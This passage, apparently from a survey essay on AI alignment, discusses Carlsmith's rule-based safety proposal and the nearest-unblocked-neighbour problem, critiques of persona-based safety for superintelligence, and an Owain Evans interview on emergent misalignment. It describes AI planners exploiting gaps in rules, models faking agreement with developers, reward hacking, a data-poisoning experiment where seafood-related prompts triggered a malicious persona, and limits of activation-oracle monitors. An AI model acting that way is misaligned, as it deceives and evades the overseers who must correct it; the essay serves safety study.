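| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

If forbidden plans make more money than permitted ones, the AI will choose any forbidden plan that the rule fails to block. The rule is equally accurate in every row, and the AI never tries to maximize or evade it. Similarly, policies overoptimize a reward model because selecting for a high score also selects for the reward model's mistakes.

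Real mistakes would not be independent. A rule that misjudges one plan will probably misjudge similar ones too, so a million variations on a few ideas would test it less than the table suggests. But a capable planner does not choose plans at random, and could find exploitable exceptions much sooner.

Carlsmith recognizes this difficulty, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. An AI that cannot use one harmful method finds the closest one that its rules allow. He hopes to reduce the problem by limiting the AI's harmful options, giving it broad instructions that cover the reasons behind the rules, and having other AIs look for gaps. Making the rules absolute would cause another problem, because an AI that must never lie might become obsessed with tiny risks of saying something false. He would therefore give each rule a large but finite weight, though a big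 enough prize could then outweigh it.

The essay also suggests that an AI's pursuit of its task and its respect for limits could come from the same motive. If an AI makes money only because its instructions tell it to, and its wish to follow instructions fails, it might also stop pursuing money and become useless rather than dangerous. This could happen, but the CoinRun agent shows that an agent can remain competent while failing to pursue the intended goal.

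One commenter would prefer to avoid the conflict by making the AI's planning aim to keep people in control. But the AI would then maximize "people in control", and a slightly wrong concept of control would come under the same pressure that Carlsmith's rules were meant to avoid.

Carlsmith's distinction is an answer to the claim that an AI's values must be perfect, because a rule can be somewhat strange and still reject every harmful plan that an agent finds. But the rule must be much more reliable than a classifier that only labels ordinary photographs, and it must be more reliable still if the agent is better at searching. Carlsmith asks for an argument that a slightly wrong rule would probably lead to a catastrophe, and says that nobody has given one yet. Nobody has shown that current training can make the rules reliable enough, either.

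### Characters with abilities that no person has

A human character might help by shaping an AI's search for plans. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the example of a robot making coffee with a baby in its way. A friendly character would probably not think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it did. The essay accepts the persona selection model as roughly true, but argues that relying on characters will fail once AI far exceeds human ability.

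The essay compares a pretrained language model to a betting market. Each trader is a rule that bets on the next word, and the rules that predict human text well have become rich. A small amount of fine-tuning moves money among traders that are already rich, so a few examples can be enough to bring out a familiar character. An odd rule that holds only up to some point in training and then changes incurs a penalty, which the essay calls a "Grue tax". In these terms, pretraining has given the model something like Goodman's entrenched predicates.

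No text in the pretraining data came from a superintelligence, however. To produce one, reinforcement learning would have to give influence to new traders that use concepts nobody has yet. The essay illustrates the problem with invented words, asking what a virtuous character of 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge". Human writing doesn't contain the answer, so the model would have to extrapolate. The essay predicts that the model's values would end up different from those that people would reach if they became superintelligent by a route they approved of. It concludes that even a moderate difference would be fatal, on the premise that value is fragile.

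In the published replies, one reader points out that people who enhanced their own minds would have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate either, so the comparison depends on how they enhanced themselves. Another expects the traits that developers strengthen to persist as a model improves, since the model is unlikely to start reasoning about what a superintelligence would do. Brown and Young's maze agents slightly support this, since they kept their early preferences through later training for a different goal. But those agents did not become vastly more capable, and the later training had only one stage.

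A third reader suggests aiming for trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability that can do safety research, a kind of character that human text can describe, and letting them work on the remaining safety problems. Carlsmith proposes much the same handover. This avoids relying on a human character to guide a superintelligence directly, but it works only if the AI researchers solve the problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. The essay's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that good characters are not a complete plan than as proof that they can't help.

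### Whether the character is the one acting

A different worry is that the character might be only a performance by a hidden, less human agent, which researchers sometimes call the "shoggoth", after a fictional monster. Owain Evans directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI and helped discover emergent misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a summer 2026 interview, he guesses that current models have little agency apart from their characters, and that when a model does something sophisticated, it does so as the assistant.

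Evans argues that deception does not show otherwise, because people also pretend. A job applicant may claim to be excited about a company to get hired, and a model that fakes agreement with its developers could be playing a character with similar motives. Evans is less sure about reward hacking. A model's pursuit of high scores might not be fully part of the assistant's character, and the assistant may in some sense find itself cheating. If so, the exception matters a great deal, because the strange drives in the first premise are supposed to come from the pursuit of reward.

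Even a recognizable character can appear under conditions that nobody would expect. In one experiment Evans describes, researchers trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with seafood included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. People can easily name both the malicious character and the topic that triggered it, but a developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to test questions about the sea. Random strings can also serve as triggers and would be even harder to guess.

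Developers might find hidden motives more easily by examining a model's internal activity. Evans and colleagues found a direction in this activity that, like GPT-4o's "toxic persona", can be increased or decreased to make a model more or less evil, but Evans cautions that they can do this without understanding how the model represents evil. Another method trains a language model, called an activation oracle, to describe internal activity in ordinary sentences. In early tests, the oracle had some success at recovering a secret word from a model playing a guessing game, but it also made things up. Evans thinks it might detect a malicious character that is currently active, but is less optimistic that it could find a trigger that is absent from the conversation.

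Such tools could also make a strange motive sound familiar. An oracle has to answer in words, so it might well describe a model pursuing something like "schmonesty" as pursuing "honesty". That description would be accurate in ordinary cases but misleading in the cases where Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic already checks models' internal activity for warning signs. In its published reports on new models, the company tracks whether a model represents an intention to deceive, or an emotion such as desperation that might lead it to cheat. Later work at Anthropic and on open-source oracles has reduced how often the oracles make things up. Evans would still study a model's behaviour as well, because bad intentions often show in what a model does or in its written reasoning.
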